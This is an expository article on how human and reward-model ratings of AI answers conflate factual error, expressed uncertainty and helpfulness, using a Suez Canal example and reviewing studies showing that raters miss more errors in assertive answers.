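# Separating factual error, expressed uncertainty and helpfulness in human ratings of AI models

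## The three properties and how people are asked to rate them

Human ratings of AI models are people's judgements of the text a language model writes. Companies collect them to compare models and train new ones, and researchers collect them to measure how good a model's answers are. For open-ended questions, raters usually give a preference score, which is either a single number for a response's overall quality or a choice of the better of two responses.

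A response may get a low preference score because it is false, because it expresses too much doubt for the user to act on it, or because it is true and confident but not what the user wanted. To infer the cause from the score, one first has to distinguish factual error, expressed uncertainty and helpfulness, which is harder than their everyday names suggest.

### Four answers to one question

Suppose a user asks in what year the Suez Canal opened. It opened in 1869, after ten years of digging that began in 1859, so a model that muddles the two dates makes a plausible mistake. Four short answers cover the cases:

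| | Plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | "It opened in 1869." | "I think it opened in 1869, but I'm not certain." |
| **Wrong** | "It opened in 1859." | "I think it opened in 1859, but I'm not certain." |

A *factual error* is a false claim in a response, however it is worded and whatever the user asked. Both answers in the bottom row contain the same error. Read literally, "I think it opened in 1859" reports a belief, which could be real even though the date is wrong. Nearly every hedged claim would be impossible to check if read this way, so a checker removes the hedge and compares the remaining claim with a source.

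Whether a response contains a factual error also doesn't depend on what the user asked. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told raters that correct information irrelevant to the prompt should pass on factuality and fail on relevance. "The Suez Canal opened in 1869" would be useless to a user who asked about the Panama Canal, but it would still contain no factual error.

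Some sentences fall outside the definition because they are neither true nor false. The annotators in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) had a separate label for these, which they applied to subjective opinions among other things. Hedges that name more than one candidate answer need their own rule. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) used an *LLM judge*, a language model that rates or compares responses in place of a person. Its instructions offered three labels (refused, correct, incorrect) and counted "maybe X or Y" as incorrect unless every candidate was right. If the right answer is 1869, "1859 or maybe 1869" gets the same label as a flat "1859", so the "incorrect" label reflects one kind of hedging as well as error.

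*Expressed uncertainty*, or hedging, is wording that signals doubt about a claim. A rater who doesn't know when the canal opened can still sort the four answers into the two columns. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) relied on this in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, where crowdworkers scored thousands of hedged sentences from 0 to 100 for the confidence each conveyed. Workers were supposed to give an outright refusal to answer a 0. A worker who gave 99 to a sentence beginning "I guess the answer is" had plainly not followed the task, and the researchers discarded the work of people whose scores were that far from those of trained annotators.

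*Assertiveness* is how confident and authoritative a response sounds, whether or not it is right. The two plain answers are equally assertive. Assertiveness overlaps with the absence of hedging, but two answers without hedges can still differ in it. For example, "Every history of the canal gives 1869" sounds more assertive than "1869". Hosking and colleagues measured assertiveness by asking raters to score how "assertive and persuasive" a response was from 1 to 5, under the heading of persuasiveness. A rater could reasonably read this as two questions, because a cautious answer with good reasons can also be persuasive.

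*Helpfulness* is how well a response serves what the user needed. On the rating form in *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the top mark for helpfulness was for a response completely in line with the spirit of the request. Helpfulness therefore depends on who is asking, as well as on truth and hedging. All four answers satisfy a user who only wants to know the century. For someone about to engrave the year on a plaque, the plain wrong answer is the worst of the four, while the hedged wrong answer might prompt them to look the date up.

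The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave, ranks responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer (OpenAI, 2025). Hedging therefore lowers the rank of a right answer and raises that of a wrong one, so a rater applying this order must find out whether a claim is true before rewarding or punishing the hedge. OpenAI has since reorganised the document around five values, one of them honesty and transparency, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

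### Why calibration needs many answers

A rater can see that an answer contains a hedge without knowing whether the hedge is the right strength. *Calibration* is how closely, over many claims, the confidence expressed matches the share that are true. Suppose readers take "probably" to mean about 70 per cent. If a model attaches "probably" to a hundred claims, its use of the word is well calibrated when about seventy of them are true.

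Tao and colleagues measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort a model's answers into bins by the confidence each one expresses. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that are correct, and they then average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

expected calibration error = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct in bin − average confidence in bin|

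Suppose 60 of 100 answers sound 90 per cent confident and 45 of those 60 are right. That is 75 per cent, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. The other 40 answers sound 60 per cent confident and 24 are right, so their gap is zero. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. Tao and colleagues exclude refusals from this calculation.

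When the formula is applied to a single answer, there is only one bin, and the share correct in it must be 0 or 1. The error is therefore smallest when a true claim sounds wholly certain or a false claim sounds wholly doubtful. The formula would count "I think it opened in 1869" as a fault, even if the model's use of "I think" matched the facts very well across a thousand dates.

A question such as "Was the uncertainty appropriate?" on a rating form asks both how much doubt the wording expresses, which the rater can see on the page, and how much doubt the claim deserved, which the rater cannot tell from one answer. A rater who has looked up the date may well judge by whether it was right, and so call the hedge on 1859 wise and the hedge on 1869 timid, even if the model had equally good grounds for both. A rater who has not looked it up has little to go on except tone and a guess at how hard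 the question is, so the two raters' scores will mean different things.

OpenAI also considers the stakes. Its rule of thumb for models is to communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake could cost money or cause physical harm. This is sensible advice for a model, but a rater who applies it must also judge the user's situation, and that judgement belongs under helpfulness.

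### What the rating form asks for

In a *pairwise choice*, the rater sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better one. The best-known example is Arena, a public website that ranks AI models. According to its *FAQ*, visitors vote before learning the models' names, and votes cast once the names are visible do not count towards the ranking. When the site was called LMArena, visitors could also declare a tie or say that neither response was good enough. Raters who compare responses do not need to agree on what a 4 out of 5 means, and *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023) describes comparison as a way to make judgements more accurate and more consistent between raters. However, the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of responses. Comparing every pair among four responses takes six judgements, while scoring them separately takes four. Wang and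 colleagues gave this growth as a reason for having each response rated on its own.

An *overall score* is a rating of a single response, often on a scale from 1 to 5. Hosking and colleagues asked raters to imagine that they had sent the prompt themselves and to say how happy they would be with the response, using whatever criteria they thought important. Raters saw two responses at a time but scored each one separately, so a form that shows responses in pairs can still collect absolute scores.

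*Yes/no error marks* record whether a particular fault is present. Hosking and colleagues used ten, including factual error, irrelevance, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. They told raters to check for factual errors using Wikipedia or Google. None of the ten covers hedging. Refusal is the closest, but a model can hedge heavily and still answer.

Error marks also differ in how much text each one covers. A "yes" for a page-long response doesn't show how many of its claims are false. In *SpanUQ* (2026), annotators marked shorter stretches of text as correct or incorrect, on factual accuracy alone. The annotators in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* judged each claim separately, recorded the web address and passage behind each verdict, and marked the wrong words in refuted claims. This cost about 7.50 US dollars per claim. Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers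 60 pence to check a whole pair of responses for errors. These payments cover different amounts of work by different numbers of people, but they suggest why many projects settle for marking whole responses.

With *attribute scales*, raters give the same response several scores. Wang and colleagues used five scales: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each runs from 0 to 4, with a written description of every level. Their correctness scale covers more than factual error, because a top score also requires that no necessary detail is missing. None of the five scales measures expressed uncertainty.

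Forms can mix these formats. The one in *SCORE* (2026), for answers about hazards, has yes/no items on whether the answer matches the right place, time, intensity and type of hazard, and a 1-to-10 scale for relevance. Raters also report how confident they are in their own evaluation. A dataset column headed "confidence" could hold either this rating or a rating of how confident the response sounds.

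### Who rates, and where the ratings go

Many raters are crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through an online platform. Hosking and colleagues recruited native English speakers on Prolific who had a perfect approval record from earlier tasks. They used separate groups to mark errors, give overall scores and rate assertiveness, so that doing one task could not influence a rater's answers on another. On Arena, the raters are members of the public who submit their own prompts.

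Some annotators get more preparation. The roughly 200 contractors who rated responses for Wang and colleagues had to pass an English assessment, then took a course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. At least two people reviewed each of their annotations.

"Expert" is a looser word, which can refer to professional knowledge or to time and care. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, compares the judgements of clinically trained experts with those of lay people and LLM judges. In Hosking and colleagues' paper, the experts are the three researchers themselves, who carefully annotated 300 examples for each error type. They put "expert" in quotation marks and conceded that their labels were not strictly unbiased. Checking the year a canal opened takes time and care more than professional knowledge.

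LLM judges now do much of this rating. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences. LLM judges appeared in less than 1 per cent of the papers before 2023 and in 46 per cent in 2025, when human evaluation appeared in 43 per cent. LLM judges fill in the same sorts of forms as people, so ambiguities in the forms affect their ratings too.

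The ratings are used mainly to rank models and to train them. Arena turns its votes into a leaderboard with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons, and it sells evaluations based on human feedback to the laboratories whose models it ranks. For training, developers use human preferences to build a *reward model*, which predicts which responses people will prefer. They then fine-tune a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reward models can also be trained on attribute ratings, which *HelpSteer2* (2024), the successor to the dataset of Wang and colleagues, supplies for this purpose. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, which may already have learned the canal's opening date from its training text. But if raters favour the plain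 1859 over the hedged 1869, their choices still push the reward model towards scoring the false answer higher.

### Reliability, validity, traits and methods

Psychologists and test designers faced these problems long before language models existed. *Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies their vocabulary to machine-written text, starting from the idea that an observed score is the sum of a true score and an error. Random error, such as a rater's lapse of attention, varies from one occasion to the next and cancels out over many ratings. Systematic error pushes scores in the same direction each time, so averaging does not remove it.

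*Reliability* is how consistent a measurement is when it is repeated. If ten crowdworkers score a batch of answers for accuracy, score the same batch again a week later, and the two sets of scores agree closely, the ratings are reliable. Numerically, reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. If observed scores have a variance of 1.0 and random error accounts for 0.3, reliability is 0.7.

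*Validity* is how well scores support the meaning people give them. Suppose all ten workers give the plain 1859 answer full marks for accuracy, both times, because the year sounds right and the sentence sounds confident. Their ratings are perfectly repeatable but wrong as a measure of factual error. Hiring a hundred more workers with the same habit would make the average more stable but no more accurate. The halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences the separate scores, is a systematic error of this kind.

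A *trait* is the property that a rating is supposed to measure, and a *method* is the way of measuring it. Factual error in the canal answers is a trait, and a crowdworker's yes/no mark and a check against a history of the canal are two methods of measuring it. Xiao and colleagues treat each rater as a separate method, and qualities such as coherence and relevance as the traits. Under this definition, five attribute scales that one person fills in on one form measure five traits with a single method.

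## What one preference score can and cannot recover

A preference score is one method that has to stand for three traits at once. To see how much it can reveal about each of them, suppose that raters reach it by simple arithmetic. They credit a response for its useful content, then take points off for factual errors and for hedging:

s = h − a·e − b·u

Here s is the preference score, h is the useful content, e is the number of factual errors and u is the amount of hedging. Hedging is scored 0 for none, 1 for a mild "probably" and 2 for "I think so, but I'm not certain". The weights a and b are the points a rater deducts for each error and each unit of hedging. Useful content is what the response would be worth to the user if it were true and stated without hedging. It is narrower than helpfulness, which already depends partly on truth and hedging.

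Real raters are less orderly than this formula assumes, but some reward models have the same form. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) explains that these models compute a weighted sum of scores for separate features. The formula is also the most favorable case for recovering the parts of s. If nobody can recover them when raters follow a fixed rule, the task will be no easier when raters are less consistent.

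### Three answers with the same score

Let an error cost two points (a = 2) and each unit of hedging cost one (b = 1). Three answers to the question about the Suez Canal then come out level:

| Answer | h | e | u | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1859." | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| "I think it opened in 1869, but I'm not certain." | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| "It opened in the nineteenth century." | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

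A rater could reasonably give all three answers a score of 2, even though the first is false, the second is heavily hedged, and the third is too vague for a user who asked for the year.

Pairwise choices lead to the same problem. The Bradley-Terry model, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, describe as a widely used basis for reward models, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

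P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(s of A − s of B)))

If A scores one point more than B, raters choose A about 73 per cent of the time. With a two-point lead, this rises to 88 per cent. The plain wrong answer and the hedged right one both score 2, so raters choose each half the time.

### Why more raters do not help

Statisticians call a quantity *identified* when different values of it would produce different data. With 100 raters, the share who choose the plain wrong answer will usually fall between 40 and 60 per cent. With 10,000, it will usually fall between 49 and 51 per cent, which gives a precise estimate of the difference between the two scores. But every combination of h, e and u that satisfies h − 2e − u = 2 predicts the same votes, so h, e and u are not identified, however many raters vote. Comparing the answer with more of the other answers doesn't help either, because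 that only makes the estimate of s more precise. All this assumes that a and b are known, and in practice they rarely are.

An even split is also ambiguous because it could mean that every rater is wavering, that half of them firmly prefer each response, or that nobody has a preference and the form made them pick. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that forced choices between two responses reveal only the average preference, so these situations produce identical data however many raters vote. A different form can distinguish them by asking the same raters twice, which reveals lasting differences between people, and by letting raters abstain, which shows how many have no preference.

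For example, suppose half the raters are strict and deduct three points for an error, the other half are lenient and deduct one, and everyone deducts one point per unit of hedging. Strict raters score an unhedged wrong answer 1 and a hedged right answer 2. Lenient raters score them 3 and 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, strict raters choose the right answer 73 per cent of the time and lenient raters 27 per cent, so the overall vote is even. Two different raters will disagree half the time, but one rater who answers twice will switch only 39 per cent of the time. The gap of 11 percentage points comes from the lasting difference between the two groups. It does not show what they differ about, because two groups that agreed on errors but disagreed about hedging could produce the same gap.

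The conflict can also lie within one person. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model people who judge by several priorities at once, such as saving the most lives and saving a family member. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which all the priorities reduce to a single score difference. It gives the same result for a rater who is torn between punishing the wrong date and punishing the hedge as for a rater who sees two identical answers and has no preference. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of comparisons needed to learn their preferences.

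Flanigan and Si also show that choices about single cases can fail to reveal priorities about behaviour across many cases. Their examples are about fairness, but the same limit applies to calibration, which can only be measured over many answers.

Reward model scores can obscure both disagreement between raters and its causes. Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses, and found clear disagreement over 39 per cent of the pairs in one and 24 per cent in the other. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt, and a smaller share involved errors. Standard reward models still favoured one response in these pairs almost as strongly as in pairs on which raters agreed.

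### When a hedge should cost less

The formula so far deducts the same amount for a hedge whether the claim is true or false. That is at odds with the ranking in OpenAI's Model Spec, which places a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. With b above zero, the formula always does the opposite. It needs an *interaction term*, which lets the effect of hedging depend on whether there is an error:

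s = h − a·e − b·u + c·e·u

For an answer with one false claim, each unit of hedging now costs b − c instead of b. If c is slightly smaller than b, a hedge on a false claim costs little. If c is larger than b, the hedge earns points. Setting c = 1.5 and using a mild hedge (u = 1) gives the Model Spec's order:

| | Plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 4 | 3 |
| **Wrong** | 2 | 2.5 |

However, this order fails with a strong hedge (u = 2), where the same weights give the wrong answer 3 points and the right answer 2. To keep the Model Spec's order, a rater must also deduct more for the error itself.

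Some evidence suggests that features of a response combine in this way. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined how length, signs of refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt influenced choices in HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic. Each feature had a weak effect alone, but their interactions influenced the choices. None of these features measures factual error, so the result is evidence that features can interact, but not evidence for this particular interaction.

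The interaction makes a single score harder to interpret, since the effect of a hedge now depends on e, which is what one hopes to infer. It also exposes an ambiguity in e, which could mean the error in the response or the error a rater notices. The two may differ, and the score reflects the error the rater notices. For example, a rater who believes that the canal opened in 1859 will treat the hedge on that date as needless and deduct the full amount.

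### What regression adds

If researchers measure errors and hedging separately in many responses that also have preference scores, they can use regression to estimate the weights that best predict the scores. LMSYS (2024), which ran the website now called Arena, did this for style. It added answer length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages to its Bradley-Terry regression, so that a model's ranking would depend less on formatting. Researchers could add counts of errors and hedges to the same regression, and their coefficients would estimate a and b.

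In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) come close to estimating b. They trained a small neural network to describe the differences between paired responses using a short list of readable features, then estimated how each feature changed a response's chance of winning, holding length constant. In HH-RLHF, responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 percentage points less often. In a Reddit dataset, definitive and unqualified answers won 8 percentage points more often.

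These figures suggest that raters often dislike hedging, but they don't measure hedging alone, because deflecting a question is different from answering it with a "probably". Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because correctness might dominate raters' choices on them. So we can't tell from the 14 points whether raters are more forgiving of a hedge when the claim is false. Movva and colleagues also point out that a feature can predict choices without causing them.

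A regression can estimate a feature's weight only if that feature differs within some pairs, so it cannot estimate b if both responses in every pair hedge equally. Errors and hedges must also vary separately. If every pair sets a plain wrong answer against a heavily hedged right one, with equal useful content, the votes depend only on a − 2b. An even split then fits a = 2 and b = 1, but it also fits a = 4 and b = 2, or raters who care about neither (a = b = 0). To separate the weights, the dataset must include both plain and hedged versions of right and wrong answers.

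Even exact weights are averages over many responses, so they do not reveal the errors in a new one. A reader can see that an unhedged answer has u = 0, so if it scores 2 and a = 2, then h − 2e = 2. The answer could have four points of useful content and one error, or two points and no error. Somebody has to check the claim to find out which, and that check would detect the error without the score.

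### The Lasso study

Hosking and colleagues ran a regression of this kind in 2023, on models that are now several generations old. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, some written by people and the rest by four language models. One group of crowdworkers marked ten types of error, and a separate group gave overall scores from 1 to 5. When the people who marked errors also gave overall scores, their scores correlated more strongly with almost every error type than the separate group's did, so looking for errors had changed what they rewarded.

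The researchers used a Lasso regression, which penalises large weights and sets the weakest ones to zero. Six of the ten error types kept a nonzero weight. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest weight, while factual error and inconsistency with the request had much smaller ones. When they left out each error type in turn, the other weights changed little.

The four error types with zero weight were also the rarest, each in under 1 per cent of outputs, and a Lasso penalty shrinks the weights of rare errors most. In the usual version, with uncorrelated yes/no marks, it shrinks a weight by α ÷ (p(1 − p)), where α is the strength of the penalty and p is the share of outputs with the error. Hosking and colleagues set α to 0.01. If they used that version, the weight of an error found in 1 per cent of outputs would shrink by about one point on the five-point scale, so raters could deduct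 most of a point for harmful text and its weight would still be zero. The penalty does not explain why factual error weighed less than refusal. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in about 6 per cent of outputs and refusals in about 2 per cent, so the penalty should have shrunk the weight of refusal more.

Hosking and colleagues concluded that a single preference score is likely to obscure factual failures. The small weight of factual errors in the score supports this, since a score that barely changes when errors are marked is a poor way to detect them. It does not show that raters care little about truth, because crowdworkers also marked the errors, and they can miss some.

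A made-up case shows how large the effect could be. Of 100 answers, 20 contain a factual error. Raters deduct two points for any error they notice, but they notice only one in four, so false answers lose half a point on average. The people who mark errors also catch one in four, independently of the raters, so the five answers they mark lose half a point on average. The other 95 include 15 unmarked false answers and lose 0.08 points on average. An ordinary regression, without the Lasso penalty, would estimate the weight of factual error as the difference, 0.42 points, even though raters deduct two points for each error they notice.

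The result depends on the two groups noticing different errors. If both noticed the same five obvious mistakes, the marks would match the deductions and the estimate would be 2. A low weight would then be better evidence that raters were indifferent to errors. Some details of the study favour the explanation that the overall raters missed errors. Agreement between crowdworkers was lowest for factual error, at 0.64 on a measure that corrects for chance, against 0.94 for refusal. Only the error markers were told to look facts up. In a follow-up experiment, crowdworkers also marked fewer factual errors than the researchers did. None of this measures how many errors the overall raters noticed, so indifference could still be part of the explanation. Researchers could test this by pointing out the errors to raters and seeing how far their scores fall.

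### When the weights are not constant

The Lasso regression also assumes that each error lowers the score by the same amount whatever else is in the response. Kitch and Shah (2026) prove in *Learning What Evaluators Value* that, under such an assumption, an uneven mix of cases can make one criterion look more important than another when the two matter equally, or even when the other matters more.

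Suppose raters give an answer 1 point if it is both true and plainly worded, and 0 otherwise, so the two properties matter equally. The dataset has 10 answers that are true and plain, 30 that are true but hedged, and 10 that are false but plain. A linear fit with one weight for each property and no constant gives truth a weight of 1/7 and plain wording a weight of 3/7. With 10 answers of each of these three kinds, both weights would be 1/3. The raters use the same rule in both cases, so a low weight for truth can come from the selection of answers alone.

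An interaction term would fix this example, but not every case. Kitch and Shah prove that when criteria have four or more levels, even regressions with interactions and rescaled criteria can, in the worst case, have an error within a constant factor of random guessing. On Tripadvisor hotel reviews, their more flexible method removed up to 69 per cent of the avoidable error left by linear regression, but this gain was modest compared with the noise in the ratings. Linear weights may therefore predict scores fairly well but still mislead anyone who reads them as a list of what raters value.

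Their method requires only that an improvement in one criterion never lowers the overall score. Hedging doesn't meet this requirement if raters follow the Model Spec's order. Removing the hedge raises the score from 3 to 4 when the date is right but lowers it from 2.5 to 2 when the date is wrong, so raters have to check the date before they can label the change an improvement.

### Raters who change their minds

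So far we have assumed that each rater has a settled view of each response, with some randomness in the choice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a small test of how settled these views are. Ten people compared answers to their own past questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68 per cent). The figure was 74 per cent where they had first called one answer much better and 59 per cent where they had called it slightly better.

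The Bradley-Terry model predicts some switching. If one answer scores one point higher than the other, a rater will make the same choice twice about 61 per cent of the time. The form also allowed "about the same", so a change was not always a reversal. With so few people the percentages are rough, but they suggest that a single "slightly better" is weak evidence of a lasting preference.

Random switching cancels out over many raters, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some inconsistency does not. They looked for cases where one person had rated the same or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, one person scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, when one person rated two prompts with the same meaning, the ratings differed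 by more than 15 points in 29 per cent of pairs.

The inconsistent raters in PluriHarms also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than consistent raters did. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that more complex statistical models could account for some of the inconsistency, and that it is unknown whether filtering out such raters produces better reward models.

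Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable where one response is clearly better. Harm is more contested than the date of a canal, but the choice between a wrong date stated plainly and a correct date stated with a hedge can also be unclear, especially to a rater who hasn't looked the date up. Ratings can also be stable without being valid, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give the same ratings each time.

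## How confident wording changes what raters report

Errors lower a preference score only if the rater notices them. If raters notice fewer errors in confident answers, tone affects the score in two ways. Raters may like or dislike the tone itself, and the tone also changes how many errors they deduct points for. Yes/no error marks would also be distorted by missed errors, although they are meant to measure only factual error. Hosking and colleagues tested for this in the second half of the paper that contains the Lasso study.

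### The assertiveness experiment

An instruction added to each prompt varied the tone of model responses. One instruction asked the model to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if it did not know the topic. Another asked it to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive. Two more asked for simple or complex language, and the baseline had no instruction about style. Raters saw the prompt and the response but not the instruction.

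Five models wrote 1,500 responses in all. The separate group of crowdworkers who rated assertiveness confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone as intended. Since an instruction could also change how many errors a model really makes, the researchers checked 300 of the responses themselves. These are the shares of responses in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

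| Instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Crowdworkers' rate ÷ researchers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

Crowdworkers marked less than a third as many factual errors in assertive responses as in cautious ones, whereas the researchers marked about twice as many in assertive responses as in cautious ones.

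If crowdworkers never marked a true claim as false, the last column would be the share of errors they caught. They may well have marked some true claims as false, especially in cautious responses, where a "maybe" makes raters suspicious. But suppose they did not, and that people who give overall scores notice errors at the same rates. In the formula s = h − a·e − b·u, with two points off for each error a rater notices, a false claim would lower an assertive response's score by 0.18 points on average and a cautious one's by 1.14. Hedging a false claim would therefore lower the score by b points for the hedge and another 0.96 because raters are more likely to spot the error. With b = 1, that is nearly twice what the rater meant to deduct for the hedge. Under the Model Spec's order, hedging a false claim should raise the score.

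### How firm the result is

The researchers' percentages come from small numbers. They fit 6 errors in 48 cautious responses, 12 in 59 baseline responses and 14 in 57 assertive ones. The usual 95 per cent interval for a difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂, is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

In the researchers' marks, errors were 12 percentage points more common in assertive responses than in cautious ones, but the interval runs from about −3 to 27, so these marks don't establish that assertive responses really contained more errors. In the crowdworkers' marks, which cover roughly 230 cautious and 290 assertive responses, errors were 5 points less common in assertive responses, with an interval from about 1 to 9.

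The gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers matters more. The crowdworkers fell short by 5 points on cautious responses and by 22 on assertive ones, an increase of 17 points with an interval of about 2 to 32. This is reasonable evidence that tone affected how closely the two groups agreed, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. These intervals are also rough, because they were calculated as if responses to the same prompt were unrelated.

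Hosking and colleagues knew what they expected to find, and a checker who isn't shown the instruction can still notice an assertive tone. The cautious instruction also raised refusals from 3.5 to 24 per cent. The researchers removed the refusals because they are hard to interpret, and report that including them does not change the conclusions much. However, models may have refused the prompts on which they would have made the most mistakes, which would make the remaining cautious responses look unusually accurate.

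The instructions changed content as well as tone. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. When the prompt asked how to make sloe gin, one model instructed to be cautious answered that it did not know and described ordinary gin instead. Crowdworkers marked 15 per cent of cautious responses as irrelevant, against 4 per cent of assertive ones. This irrelevance could also have raised the number of factual errors they marked in cautious responses, since the same paper found that crowdworkers mark more factual errors in an answer that belongs to a different prompt.

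Crowdworkers were also paid 60 pence a pair and earned a median of more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time they had to read a prompt and two responses, look for seven kinds of error in each response, check facts online and give overall scores. Tone may influence people's ratings less when they have time to look things up.

Haste in looking things up cannot fully explain the difference, because crowdworkers also found fewer errors in assertive responses when the check needed no search. They were asked to mark responses that misrepresented the request, such as a summary that misreported an article shown on the screen. Crowdworkers found fewer of these errors in assertive responses than in cautious ones (2.6 against 8.5 per cent), while the researchers found slightly more (19.3 against 14.6 per cent). Complex language had no comparable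 effect. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 5.1 per cent of the simply worded responses and 4.4 per cent of the complex ones, so they were not just reacting to any change of style.

Assertive responses also got higher overall scores. The correlation between assertiveness and quality was 0.68, so a linear fit would explain 46 per cent of the variation in quality. Different people gave the two ratings, so one person's general impression can't have caused the correlation. But a response may sound assured because it is good, and refusals, if included, would strengthen the correlation because they are both unassertive and unhelpful. The effects of the instructions are better evidence of cause. The cautious instruction produced the worst-rated responses, while the assertive instruction raised scores only slightly above the baseline. This suggests that raters disliked doubt more than they liked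 confidence.

### Dislike of doubt or liking for confidence

To tell whether raters like confidence or only dislike doubt, researchers need to compare the confident and doubtful versions of an answer with a plain one. Raters who like confidence should prefer "I'm certain it opened in 1869" to "It opened in 1869". Raters who only dislike doubt should rate those two the same and rate "I'm not sure, maybe it opened in 1869" lower.

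In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for such phrases in four preference datasets used to train an open-source reward model. Raters slightly disliked expressed doubt, but they did not favour stated certainty over plain texts. Doubt markers appeared in 5.02 per cent of rejected texts and 4.47 per cent of chosen ones, and certainty markers appeared in 2.95 per cent of rejected texts and 2.72 per cent of chosen ones. In paired comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9 per cent more often than texts with either kind of marker, and they chose texts with doubt markers 8 per cent less often than texts with certainty markers.

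Raters may have rejected hedged texts partly because those texts were more often wrong, since the texts in each pair differed in more than their markers of certainty or doubt. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models from 2023 to express their confidence, answers with doubt markers were right 32 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for answers with certainty markers. If the datasets have a similar pattern, even raters who cared only about truth would reject hedged texts more often.

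The wording affected the reward model's scores much more than it affected people's choices. The researchers gave the model questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's", with no city named. They compared its scores with the choices of 25 people who saw similar openings in a trivia game, where they could either rely on an AI agent called Marvin or look up the answer themselves.

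| Opening words | Mean reward | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | 86% |
| Certainty marker | 0.82 | 89% |
| Doubt marker | −1.86 | 10% |

The reward model scored expressions of doubt lowest, but it also scored expressions of certainty well below plain wording. It appears to have learned to penalise any comment on certainty. These scores come from one early reward model rating unfinished sentences, so they are weaker evidence than later tests in which researchers edited complete answers and had reward models and LLM judges score them.

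People, by contrast, treated plain statements almost exactly like ones that expressed certainty. This helps to explain why raters don't prefer answers that say "I'm certain", because a plain answer already sounds confident. A dislike of doubt is therefore enough to make raters favour confident answers, including false ones. The players' reluctance to rely on doubtful answers doesn't necessarily mean they would rate those answers poorly, since it is sensible to look up a doubtful answer.

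The effect also depended heavily on the phrase. Players relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4 per cent of the time, on "It is probable it's" 24 per cent, on "I think it's" 44 per cent and on "It is likely it's" 68 per cent. A form that records only whether an answer contains a hedge would treat all four alike.

### Studies that hold the answer fixed

A cleaner test keeps the content the same and changes only how confident the wording sounds. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, ran this kind of test on explanations of moral judgements about pictures. They left some explanations sound and gave others an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail. Then they edited words to make the tone hedged ("perhaps"), neutral ("likely") or confident ("definitely"). Each of 800 participants saw one explanation and said whether it contained an error, how far they agreed with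 the verdict and whether they would trust the system.

Participants reported an error in 50.4 per cent of hedged explanations, 47.0 per cent of neutral ones and 40.5 per cent of confident ones. Agreement and trust hardly changed. This supports Hosking and colleagues on the main point, with a design in which tone could not alter the number of errors. It also suggests that tone can change how often people report errors without noticeably changing an overall rating.

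The percentages appear to pool sound and flawed explanations. They average 46 per cent, which lies between the average rates at which participants reported errors in flawed explanations (58 per cent) and sound ones (16 per cent). Some of the drop could therefore be fewer false alarms about sound explanations. The result also may not apply to factual errors, because a rater can't look up a flaw in a moral argument as they could a false date.

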